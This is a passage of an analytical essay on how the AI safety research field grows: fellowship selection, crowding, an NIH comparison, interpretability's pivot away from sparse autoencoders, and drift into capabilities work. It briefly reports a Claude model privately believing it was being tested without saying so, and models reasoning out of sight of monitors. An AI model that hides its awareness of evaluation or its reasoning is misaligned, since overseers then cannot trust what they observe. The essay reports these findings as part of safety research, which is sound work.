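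Low acceptance rates improve the quality of entrants only as far as selectors can recognise ability. Suppose a programme's assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with actual ability, which would be respectable for a hiring process. If it accepts the top 3% by score, they will average 1.1 standard deviations above the typical applicant, compared with 2.3 if the assessments were perfect. It will also reject about four out of five of the applicants whose ability is in the top 3%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that a few programmes receive thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers can't spend long on each, which is a reason to expect errors like these.

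With the same correlation, MATS's move from accepting 33% of applicants to accepting 4.3% would raise the average fellow's quality by half a standard deviation, provided the applicants stayed equally good. If wider publicity made the average applicant half a standard deviation weaker, there would be no gain.

Kidd and a critic disagreed about whether MATS participants had got worse. Kidd said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen consistently. The critic thought it obvious that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and said that half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd believed this was false, but agreed that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy. MATS had often tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people took part.

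Much of this disagreement is about which qualities matter. If alignment mostly needs people who can run good experiments, Kidd's measures are relevant and suggest that entrants have improved. But a coding test is weak evidence of whether someone can work out which experiments would help, and alignment may need that ability more. The critic also suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted machine-learning skills. Ratings broken down by mentor would help test this, but Kidd hasn't published them.

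The critic also worried about large intakes because people whom a field attracts and then rejects may try to game its tests or push it to lower its standards, making good applicants harder to identify. Kidd replied that MATS hadn't felt much such pressure, though it might come later.

Kidd also argued that a larger field would achieve more even if its average researcher were weaker. That is right if the newcomers do useful work and don't reduce what others achieve. If 900 researchers producing half a unit each join 100 producing one unit each, the average falls but the total rises from 100 units to 550. Anyone who credits an early researcher with those 900 later years at full value would overstate that researcher's contribution. The lower average is also a reason for slower growth if training the 900 takes mentors away from better research.

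In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety work, said that the field was getting smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top tenth. They were announcing a three-month residency for people who want to manage programmes, run organisations or do other non-research work, so they had an interest in saying that the field needed such people more.

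Their evidence came from two years of running programmes and conversations with about 30 senior people. They did not estimate what additional researchers had produced. They reported that a research vacancy often gets dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a non-research vacancy may get between none and five. If so, one more qualified applicant for a research job changes little, because somebody almost as good would have taken it. But the work may still be very valuable, and creating one more research job could be worth far more than finding one more applicant. The claim is therefore a better argument against crediting someone for recruiting a researcher who displaced another good candidate than against expanding the field.

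### Easy problems and hard problems

Even able, well-trained newcomers may add little if they work on the wrong things. John Wentworth, whom Soares regards as a research leader, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field now works on problems because they are easy, regardless of whether solving them would help people survive advanced AI.

Wentworth imagines two recent graduates with short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and she moves into governance. Bob studies debate, produces some small but visible results, gets more funding and stays in the field. Neither has helped with what Wentworth considers the hard part of alignment.

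This process could change a field within a few years. Suppose newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year half of those on hard problems leave the field, compared with a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, 12.5% of the first group and 73% of the second remain, so 85% of the researchers who stayed work on easy problems. They then mentor the next cohort and review its work.

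Wentworth also thinks individuals turn away from hard problems without noticing. They briefly glimpse the real difficulty, see no way to begin and go back to something easier, which they can always justify. He blames recruitment. Many newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he thinks the clubs' typical members lack the skills to see a way into the hard problems. He would recruit people at roughly the level of a physicist a few years past their doctorate, and keep them somewhat separate from the existing field.

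Most of this argument depends on Wentworth's explicit assumption that the popular agendas don't address the hard part. Someone who thinks debate could work would say that Bob is making progress and that Alice is sensibly leaving a problem nobody can solve yet. One reviewer made this objection and added that most work in most fields is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. Another found the account of people turning away insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

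The selection process is still plausible if some important problems take years to show results. It could occur even if later entrants are just as able, because a brilliant newcomer on a one-year grant has the same reason as everyone else to choose a project that will produce a paper within the year. Longer grants might therefore help more than recruiting physicists.

Growth can also reduce the share of people who work on hard problems while increasing their number. Kidd said the proportion of MATS fellows with a strong talent for new conceptual directions seemed to have fallen, but there were probably more of them in total. If the field had ten such people among 30 and now has 50 among 1,000, their share has dropped from a third to a twentieth but their number has grown fivefold. They would be worse off only if the other 950 made it harder for them to get money, mentors or attention.

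In 2023, critics of mass recruitment said that fast-growing programmes would produce more researchers than there were jobs, move people into capabilities work and fill the field with people who repeat their mentors' opinions. MATS responded to some of these concerns that year. It pointed out that three of its alumni had already started teams or organisations that could hire others, and said it offered a four-month extension because some fellows needed more than two months to show their ability. It also argued that most fellows would have gone into AI anyway, since the median fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. Three years later, MATS reported that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 worked in alignment, transparency or security.

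To discourage fellows from deferring to their mentors, MATS asked each fellow to write a plan explaining what danger their research addressed and how the research would help. It housed fellows with people from other research groups and told them to learn their mentors' views without simply adopting them. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

These are sensible precautions, but MATS mostly described what it did and gave little evidence of the effect on fellows' thinking. One of its reassurances was that fellows spend far more time with each other than with their mentors. This may make them less deferential, but it also gives them less of the expert supervision that employers say they lack. Independent thinking within a project also doesn't prevent the selection Wentworth describes, because fellows still need visible results to get their next job or grant.

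### The doubling of the NIH budget

American biomedicine shows what can happen when a field grows quickly and then stops growing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most academic biomedical research in the United States. Between 1998 and 2003 its budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Congress and the Bush administration then nearly froze the budget, and by 2007 inflation had cut its real value to 6.6% below its 2004 level.

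In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, the economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2008) found that research output did not surge to match the increase in funding. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising steadily, without speeding up much. This is only weak evidence that the money did less than it could have, because nobody knows what would have happened if funding had grown more slowly, and paper counts are a poor measure of quality.

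The effects on careers were clearer. During the doubling, laboratories took on many more postdocs, who competed for independent positions after the growth ended. The NIH cut the number of new grants by 20% between 2003 and 2006, but applications kept rising because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each grant they won.

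Freeman and Van Reenen explain this by comparing new researchers to new machines in a factory. A company buys many machines when demand is rising, and few once it has enough, even if demand stays high. Research openings similarly depend on how fast the field is growing. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 35% a year and loses 5% of its members has 400 openings a year. If growth slows to 10%, it has only 150, although the field is still growing. A training system that had expanded to fill 400 openings would then produce 250 more people a year than the field could hire.

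Alignment could face the same problem, since its technical workforce has been doubling about every two and a third years, whereas the NIH budget took five years to double. The field also depends heavily on one donor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. If Coefficient Giving changed its plans, many recent fellows could be left without work. Other donors might fund some of them, or AI companies might hire them, and the review forecasts that total funding will rise.

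Freeman and Van Reenen also warn that scarce grants may push scientists away from big questions and towards manageable topics that reviewers already like. Wentworth complains about the same pattern, but here it comes from competition for money and would affect even the most able researchers. If Freeman and Van Reenen are right, a period of fast growth could make research more cautious for years after it ends.

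They recommend gradual growth, because doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles its costs, but they accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better. A field that expects powerful AI within a few years has less reason to worry about what happens to its postdocs in ten years. It also has less to gain from the people its recruits might later train. In the mentor model, someone who starts training in 2026 becomes a mentor in 2030 at the earliest, and the first people they train become mentors in 2034. If powerful AI arrives before then, most of the value of recruiting that person will have to come from their own research.

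## Many researchers on the same problems

Crowding is the fall in the marginal value of a researcher's work as more people work on the same problems. It could make a later year of alignment research worth less than an early one even if every newcomer were as able and as well trained as the people already in the field. When three people work on a problem, a fourth can easily find something useful that nobody is doing, but when 300 people work on it, somebody has probably already started on whatever the next person thinks of.

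### The idea-production function

Economists who study long-run growth have a standard formula for how researchers produce ideas. With slightly different letters from those of Jones (2005), in *Growth and Ideas*, it is

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent λ determines how the number of new ideas changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. Jones suggests that λ may be below 1 because people duplicate one another's work.

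The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Earlier discoveries can make researchers more productive, which raises φ. But people may also find the easiest ideas first, leaving ones that are harder to find, which lowers φ. If the second effect is stronger, φ is negative.

Suppose a field grows from 3 researchers to 300 while A stays the same. One more researcher adds an amount proportional to L^(λ−1). If λ is 0.5, that is 1/√L, so the 301st researcher adds about a tenth as much as the fourth did. If λ is 0.8, the 301st adds about 40% as much as the fourth. Returns might also be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of L adds the same number of ideas. One more researcher then adds an amount proportional to 1/L, so the 301st adds about a hundredth as much as the fourth.

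Researchers may not notice this duplication from their own output. If λ is 0.5, one more researcher raises the field's total output by only half of what the average researcher produces. A newcomer may write as many good papers as everyone else, but other people would have produced half of what is in them anyway.

Researchers keep adding to the stock of ideas, A, though. If the number of researchers, L, grows steadily for long enough and φ is below 1, A eventually grows in proportion to L^(λ/(1−φ)). With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers has the following effects.

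| φ | Growth in the stock of ideas | What one more researcher adds, compared with when there were 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3-fold | 0.03 |
| 0 | 10-fold | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 22-fold | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 1 |
| 0.6 | 316-fold | 3 |

The two effects cancel when λ and φ add up to 1. If the sum is below 1, crowding has the larger effect and each later researcher adds less than an early one did, while above 1 each adds more. So later years can be at least as valuable as early ones despite severe duplication, if old ideas help enough with new ones. This help is the same gain that later researchers get from better concepts and tools, so a calculation that already includes that gain shouldn't count it again.

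### Diminishing returns and an uncertain deadline

Early researchers have an advantage in the formula because few others are working at the same time. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, where only the total work done by the deadline matters, the advantage comes instead from the combination of diminishing returns, expected growth and an uncertain deadline.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that people will need a solution in ten years, when the field will have worked 1,000 researcher-years. Otherwise they will need it in thirty years, after 10,000 researcher-years. With logarithmic returns, one extra year adds an amount proportional to one divided by the total:

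- A year worked now adds 0.1/1,000 + 0.9/10,000 = 0.00019 units.
- A year worked twenty years from now adds 0.9/10,000 = 0.00009 units.

The exchange rate is 2.1, even though the early deadline is unlikely. It would be 1.35 if total progress rose with the square root of total work, and only 1.1 if returns didn't diminish at all. Cotton-Barratt warns that the model's results depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption, and these figures support this.

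Exactly how uncertain we are about a problem's difficulty matters less. If guesses about one problem's difficulty span six orders of magnitude and guesses about another's span three, an extra unit of work on the first is worth half as much, other things being equal. This twofold difference is small compared with the tenfold difference in total work.

Cotton-Barratt's second model, in which any percentage increase in the work done so far lasts, favours small fields much more strongly. One more researcher-year raises the total by 1% when people have put 100 into a problem, but the same increase takes 22 researcher-years once they have put in 2,200. With logarithmic returns, a lasting 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the exchange rate is 22 later years for one early year. This figure already includes the later work that the early year leads to, so also crediting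 the early researcher with recruits would count that work twice.

Being ready for an early deadline also looks less valuable in hindsight. Between 2015 and 2025, nobody built an AI powerful enough to require a finished solution to alignment, so the early researchers had provided some insurance that went unused. A funder in 2015 was right to value that insurance, but it adds little to a list of what those researchers achieved. Cotton-Barratt expected this to discourage people. If someone correctly puts the chance of early AI at 1%, their work will later look like a waste of time in most of the other 99% of cases.

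### What happened when Soviet mathematicians arrived

Jones wrote of the idea-production function that "we have little reason to believe that it is correct". Borjas and Doran (2012) quote that warning in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, then measure what happened when a large group of researchers suddenly joined a field.

From the 1930s, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals, and the authorities read their letters to foreigners. Soviet and American mathematicians therefore specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, there were 1.4 Soviet papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of its active mathematicians moved to the United States, which already had about 29,400. They increased the total by only about 1%, but they were unusually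 prolific and worked on a narrow range of subjects. Their share of American papers rose from almost nothing to about 12% in the ten most Soviet-style subjects, but stayed below 4% in the ten most American-style ones.

Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet mathematics to those whose work did not. They estimate that a perfect overlap reduced an American's output by 0.13 papers a year after 1992, or 2.2 papers by 2008. The average American published 6.8 papers over that period, so the reduction is about a third. Few people overlapped that much. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63. Americans with more overlap also became less likely to write a very influential paper, and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing.

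The émigrés did bring useful ideas. A Soviet visitor helped Persi Diaconis of Harvard with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, after he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. But the drop in Americans' papers roughly cancelled out the papers the émigrés wrote. Borjas and Doran found no sign that total output had grown much, which means λ in the formula was close to zero.

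They attribute this to limits on jobs and attention. Universities could not quickly create more posts, so an émigré who got one often kept an American out. Readers can also absorb only so many theorems, so reasonably good papers went unread. The limit on jobs has mattered less in alignment, because employers and funders have created hundreds of jobs as the field has grown. It would matter more if funding stopped rising, and it may already matter for the research vacancies that attract dozens of qualified applicants. The limit on attention applies in any field, though the number of papers is a poor measure of ideas when journals have a fixed number of pages.

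### Large fields and falling productivity

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked at attention across science, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They count a paper as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite the work it built on. The first two rows below are their estimates, and the third is the second multiplied by the number of papers.

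| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share in the top 5% of all papers for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number in that top 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans think that people with too much to read fall back on the papers they already know, and that authors then present their work as an extension of those papers because reviewers may not understand it otherwise.

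Chu and Evans conclude that a flood of papers may slow fundamental progress. But the number of highly disruptive papers still rises about sevenfold when the total number of papers rises a hundredfold, even though each extra paper is much less likely to change a field. If papers stand in for researchers, this matches the idea-production function with λ at about 0.4.

The age of a field might explain some of this. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a small new field may try many directions until it settles on a productive set of ideas, which then helps it grow. They found that size still mattered after accounting for the passage of time, but they can't rule out other causes.

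AI safety is still at the small end of their range. In 2026, two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted about 1,000 papers on it, out of about 12,000 in all. But many people who read the safety papers also follow the rest of machine learning, so safety researchers may face the same overload as researchers in a large field, even though their own field is small.

Research can also become less productive over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared rates of progress with the number of researchers in various industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity had fallen sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

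This figure doesn't distinguish crowding (a low λ) from a shortage of easy ideas (a low φ), since either could produce it. It also depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, so measuring progress by the number of transistors added would show a large rise in productivity.

It is also unclear how to apply the figure to another field. It amounts to a fall of about 7% a year over four decades. At that rate, an alignment researcher's output would have halved between 2015 and 2025. But the number of alignment researchers grew about twentyfold in that decade, roughly as much as the number of chip researchers grew in four decades. If productivity falls with headcount rather than with time, an alignment researcher in 2025 achieved about a twentieth of what one did in 2015. The slower fall seems more likely, because alignment researchers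 get new AI systems to study every few months, whereas chip designers had pursued the same goal for decades.

Together, these studies make it likely that λ is well below 1 in established fields. They provide much less evidence about φ, which is probably higher in a young field than in an old one.

### How alignment researchers are spread over topics

Crowding happens within a problem, so it depends on how a field's researchers are spread across problems. Three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted 2,328 safety papers since 2019. About 28% of these are on interpretability and 20% on training models to behave as intended. Another 13% are on resisting inputs designed to fool a model, and 12% are on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Just over 1% (27 papers) are on agent foundations.

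These shares are rough because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. Conference papers also leave out much of the field's work. For example, only nine of the papers are about control, the study of how to get useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to cause harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 22 works on control from one year.

The review also gives rough numbers of full-time researchers for many agendas, including 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering neural networks and ten or fewer for each of several theoretical agendas. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and probably counted some people under more than one, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an error.

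Suppose two equally promising topics have 150 and six researchers. With λ at 0.5, a newcomer adds five times as much to the smaller topic. With logarithmic returns, they add 25 times as much. But a topic may be small because informed people think it will fail. If the smaller topic is only a fifth as promising, its advantage disappears when λ is 0.5 and falls to fivefold with logarithmic returns. People who agree about crowding can therefore still disagree about where a newcomer should go, because they disagree about how promising each topic is.

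The topics people choose also depend on where they come from. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from outside the organisations that counts of the field usually include. Researchers from mainstream machine learning may prefer topics close to what they already study, such as robustness, which would leave other topics as neglected as before.

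### The case of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is a good test of whether crowding has wasted effort, because many people adopted the same method, the sparse autoencoder, within a few years. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Any one of these numbers may help represent many unrelated concepts, so it's hard to tell what the model is representing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each item matches one concept a person would recognise.

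*Shallow review* lists 44 works on this kind of method in the year to November 2025, more than for any other interpretability agenda, and estimates that 50 to 100 people were working on it full time. Yet in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built on sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user requests than a much simpler method that used the activations directly. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

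The team later explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues. They had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. They now choose problems that seem important for making AGI go well, and judge their progress by experiments. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested.

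Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team was putting more effort into work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret, and this had proved difficult. Lindsey also gave reasons unrelated to the old agenda's results. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Models have also misbehaved in ways that now need investigating.

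If the only purpose was to learn whether sparse autoencoders worked, one could conclude that dozens of researcher-years were wasted, because a small group could have done most of what was needed. Suppose each researcher-year spent on a method has a one-in-ten chance of revealing its main weakness. After 20 researcher-years, there is an 88% chance that somebody has found it. Another 55 make finding it almost certain, but add only 12 percentage points.

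But people also learned things that a small group might have missed, and the method still has uses. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and described a new version. A newer method has a similar form. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The similarity makes it likely that the earlier work on sparse autoencoders had some influence, though the researchers might have thought of the new method without it.

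The speed of the change also suggests that the effort was not entirely wasteful. Two leading teams reconsidered their main agenda within about two years, so lock-in was not complete. But many people were still publishing on sparse autoencoders months after DeepMind's negative results. Some had probably started before those results, and others may have had good reasons to disagree with them. Most plausibly, the first few dozen researcher-years were normal exploration and many of the later ones added little. Both teams have also moved towards practical work on current models, which may become the next crowded topic if others follow.

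This affects how much credit an early interpretability researcher gets for the people who followed. If a topic grows from 5 researchers to 125 and λ is 0.5, an extra researcher-year adds a fifth as much as it did at the start. Ten later years credited to one early year are therefore worth about two early years, before allowing for better tools.

### Being early in a problem

The number of people already working on a problem depends only loosely on the date. Someone who joined reverse-engineering in 2025 had more than a hundred colleagues, but someone who starts on a neglected problem in 2026 is still early and has much better tools than anyone had in 2015. A recent example is monitoring the reasoning that a model doesn't write down, which was hardly a problem until models could do much of their reasoning that way.

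A researcher can have few colleagues without being early. Someone who takes up agent foundations in 2026 joins a small group, but others have worked on it for more than a decade and have probably tried many of the obvious ideas. In the idea-production function, L is small but A is not. Whether the newcomer gains or loses from this depends on φ. Earlier theorems may give them a better starting point, or the remaining questions may be the hardest.

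A count of later researcher-years should therefore record which problems people worked on. With λ at 0.5, ten people who join 100 others on one problem raise its yearly output by about 0.5 units, where one unit is what one person working alone produces in a year. If the same ten people open a new problem instead, they produce 3.2 units a year. If the two problems matter equally, whoever recruited the ten people deserves about six times as much credit when they open the new problem, even though the apparent multiplier is the same.

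## Researchers and results that move into capabilities work

Crowding can push the value of a later researcher-year close to zero but not below it. The value could become negative through drift, which is the movement of safety-motivated people or their results into capabilities work. If that work brings powerful AI sooner, everyone else has less time to make it safe.

Researchers move into capabilities work when they change jobs, for instance from a safety fellowship to a team that trains a company's next model. Their results can also be used for capabilities work without a job change, because a method that gets a model to follow instructions also makes the model easier to sell. Some people who fear what AI might do found or lead companies that build it, usually hoping to be more careful than their rivals.

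### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose that a share d of later researcher-years goes into capabilities work, and that each of those years does h times as much harm as a year of safety work does good. If a year of safety work is worth one unit, the average value of a later year is

(1 − d) − d × h = 1 − d − d·h

If 10% of later researcher-years go to capabilities work (d = 0.1), and each of those years does twice as much harm as a year of safety work does good (h = 2), then 100 later years produce 90 units of value and 20 units of harm. The net value averages 0.7 units per year, so drift alone reduces an apparent multiplier of ten to seven. The net value becomes negative when h exceeds (1 − d)/d.

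| Share that drifts (d) | Average value if h = 0.1 | If h = 1 | If h = 5 | If h = 20 | Sign reverses when h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 49 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.10 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −3.20 | 4 |

Some people also leave for work that has no effect on AI. If 80% of recruits work on safety, 5% on capabilities and 15% on something else, the average is 0.8 − 0.05h, which becomes negative when h exceeds 16 instead of 19.

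What recruits would have done otherwise matters more. Suppose ten of 100 recruits end up in capabilities work, but eight of those ten would have gone into it anyway. Recruitment then adds only two capabilities researchers, and it does net harm only if h exceeds 45. If recruitment draws people away from capabilities jobs, it can even reduce capabilities work overall.

### What former fellows do

The best data on d come from fellowships. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay got a similar figure for nine programmes, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows.

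Much less is known about the remaining fifth. Some return to universities or ordinary technology jobs, which MATS counts as a success if they do more work relevant to alignment or gain skills for a later alignment job. Clay roughly estimated that about 30 of the 647, or 4.5%, worked at the companies building the most capable models but outside their safety teams. At that rate, with 80% of fellows in safety, the sign would reverse when h exceeds about 18.

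MATS has given different figures for how many of its alumni work on capabilities. In its 2024 survey of former fellows, it found that 1.4% did, or one person out of 72. But in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS said its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% work on safety, that ratio puts 10% in capabilities, and the net effect becomes negative if each person in capabilities does more than eight times as much harm as each person in safety does good.

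Non-response could explain a gap of this size. Only 46% of alumni answered the 2024 survey, so about 85 did not. If a fifth of those 85 had gone into capabilities work, the true share would be about 11%. Clay estimates that the LinkedIn profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. The profiles include 218 people from MATS, which claimed 446 alumni, according to one reader. That reader suspected that people who had left AI safety were less likely to mention the fellowship. If the profiles cover 40% of alumni and only half of the others work on safety, the overall share working on safety is 62%, not 80%.

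Job labels are also unreliable. MATS listed three alumni who described themselves as working on capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third worked on start-ups intended to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work. Two of the three answered too late for the published statistics, and including them would raise the 1.4% figure to about 4%. It is just as easy to undercount capabilities work, since someone who makes a company's chatbot more helpful may reasonably call the job alignment.

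A later survey doesn't settle the matter. In an analysis of answers from 2025, MATS put most members of each group at an AI safety organisation and also put most at a leading AI company, so many people must be in both categories. Neither category shows what they work on. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that some programmes give different placement figures on different pages, and its author knew of no study of what fellows would have done without a fellowship.

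These numbers are reasonably consistent with 4 to 12% of researchers working on capabilities. The estimate applies mostly to people who joined in the 2020s, and it leaves out those who stayed in safety jobs but whose results moved into capabilities work.

The share also doesn't show who left. AI companies can choose whom to hire, and one alignment researcher thought a capabilities job would probably pay ten times as much. If 10% of recruits drift and are twice as productive as those who stay, the sign reverses at 4.5 instead of 9, because the field loses more when they leave and the companies gain more. MATS tries to discourage people who mainly want an AI career by paying much less than an industry internship and asking applicants detailed questions about AI safety.

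### What one more capabilities researcher does

Estimates of h are even rougher. In 2023 MATS judged that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers did things like image generation, which had little to do with dangerous AI, and that safety had more easy problems left. This puts h between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, more than five sixths of recruits would have to move into capabilities work for the average value to be negative. The person from MATS who gave the ratio of eight to one has since suggested that h is nearer 0.01, but that 0.1 would not be crazy.

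A simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and powerful AI arrives once the capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work. One more researcher-year of capabilities work brings the arrival forward by 1/10,000 of a year. The 1,000 safety researchers would have worked a tenth of a researcher-year in that time, so h is 0.1. In this model it doesn't matter when the extra capabilities year is worked, because only the total counts.

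But these estimates are for typical researchers, and a few people may do most of the harm. If one recruit in a thousand does as much harm as 1,000 safety researchers do good, that person cancels out the good done by all the others. A survey of 72 people would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person. The benefits could be just as concentrated. Marius Hobbhahn says that the safety organisation Apollo Research definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, and MATS reports that a tenth of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organisations.

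### Training with human feedback

The main argument over whether a few people did great harm is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues tried on Atari games in 2017. They saw it as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Ngo argues in the second post of *What just happened?* that the engineering that followed was hard to distinguish from what a far-sighted person would have done just to make AI more capable.

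At OpenAI, Amodei argued that safety research needed a language model strong enough to have a real conversation about human values. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy internally, while Irving supported it. In 2021 several alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make a model more honest. One member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another OpenAI researcher recalled telling everyone involved at the time that making models more honest was a poor reason for the project.

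ChatGPT's release in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has argued that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model simply to imitate good conversations, without RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this defence, and Ngo sides with Habryka. Ngo points out that OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times as large, which Ngo takes to have learned by imitation. Ngo also says that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot had no RLHF and often behaved bizarrely.

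The test may exaggerate the gap, since the smaller model had learned from the testers' own preferences. Ngo accepts that allowing for this could greatly reduce the factor of 100. So RLHF probably made chatbots noticeably better, but the size of h depends on how much longer OpenAI would have needed to produce a good enough chatbot without it, and neither example shows that.

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF could make matters worse later. People would underestimate AI for longer, leaving unused potential that researchers call an overhang, and then invest suddenly. Progress would be slower at first but faster and more abrupt afterwards. Suppose RLHF brings powerful AI forward from ten years away to eight, but stretches the final, most dangerous stage from one year to two. The final stage is then one year longer, and the period before it is three years shorter. This is better overall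 only if a year of safety research in the final stage is worth more than three earlier years.

Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, while assuming that something else would hold progress back. If they speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, little remains to limit progress except the supply of hardware, which can also expand. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

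One reader replied that overhang arguments are compatible with powerful AI coming sooner. The claim is only that AI will improve more slowly once it is close to dangerous, because fewer chips will exist by then. This could be true even if AI improves itself mainly through better software, because software still needs chips to run on. Another reader thought the timing had worked out badly, because AI now seems likely to start improving itself just as the supply of chips is growing fastest. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI that people cannot easily check, defended RLHF but agreed that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

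### Whether others would have built the same systems

If another company would soon have released something like ChatGPT, the alignment researchers who worked on it did little to speed up AI progress. Google, Facebook and Nvidia all had AI labs, and many academics worked on similar problems. One of Ngo's readers thought the safety movement had brought progress forward by two to four years at most.

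Ngo answers that the rivals closest behind OpenAI in 2022 also depended on safety-motivated researchers. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to the first two GPT models because they expected AI to learn from something more like having a body in a simulated world. Irving then arrived from OpenAI and argued for language models. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said a real chatbot needed it.

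In its first paper, Anthropic presented training a general assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as alignment work. In Ngo's view, the company was creating a capable assistant to have something to align. So if each of the three groups told itself that somebody else would build a chatbot anyway, each was partly relying on the other two.

This reply is good over months but weaker over several years. Computing power was getting cheaper, and Ngo himself uses this fact to reject the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could have come only from OpenAI. The acceleration was probably between a few months and a few years. Even that could be a large loss. If 1,000 people work on safety when powerful AI arrives, losing two years means losing 2,000 researcher-years, almost as many as the whole technical field worked from 2015 to 2025. The lost time would do even more damage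 to serial research.

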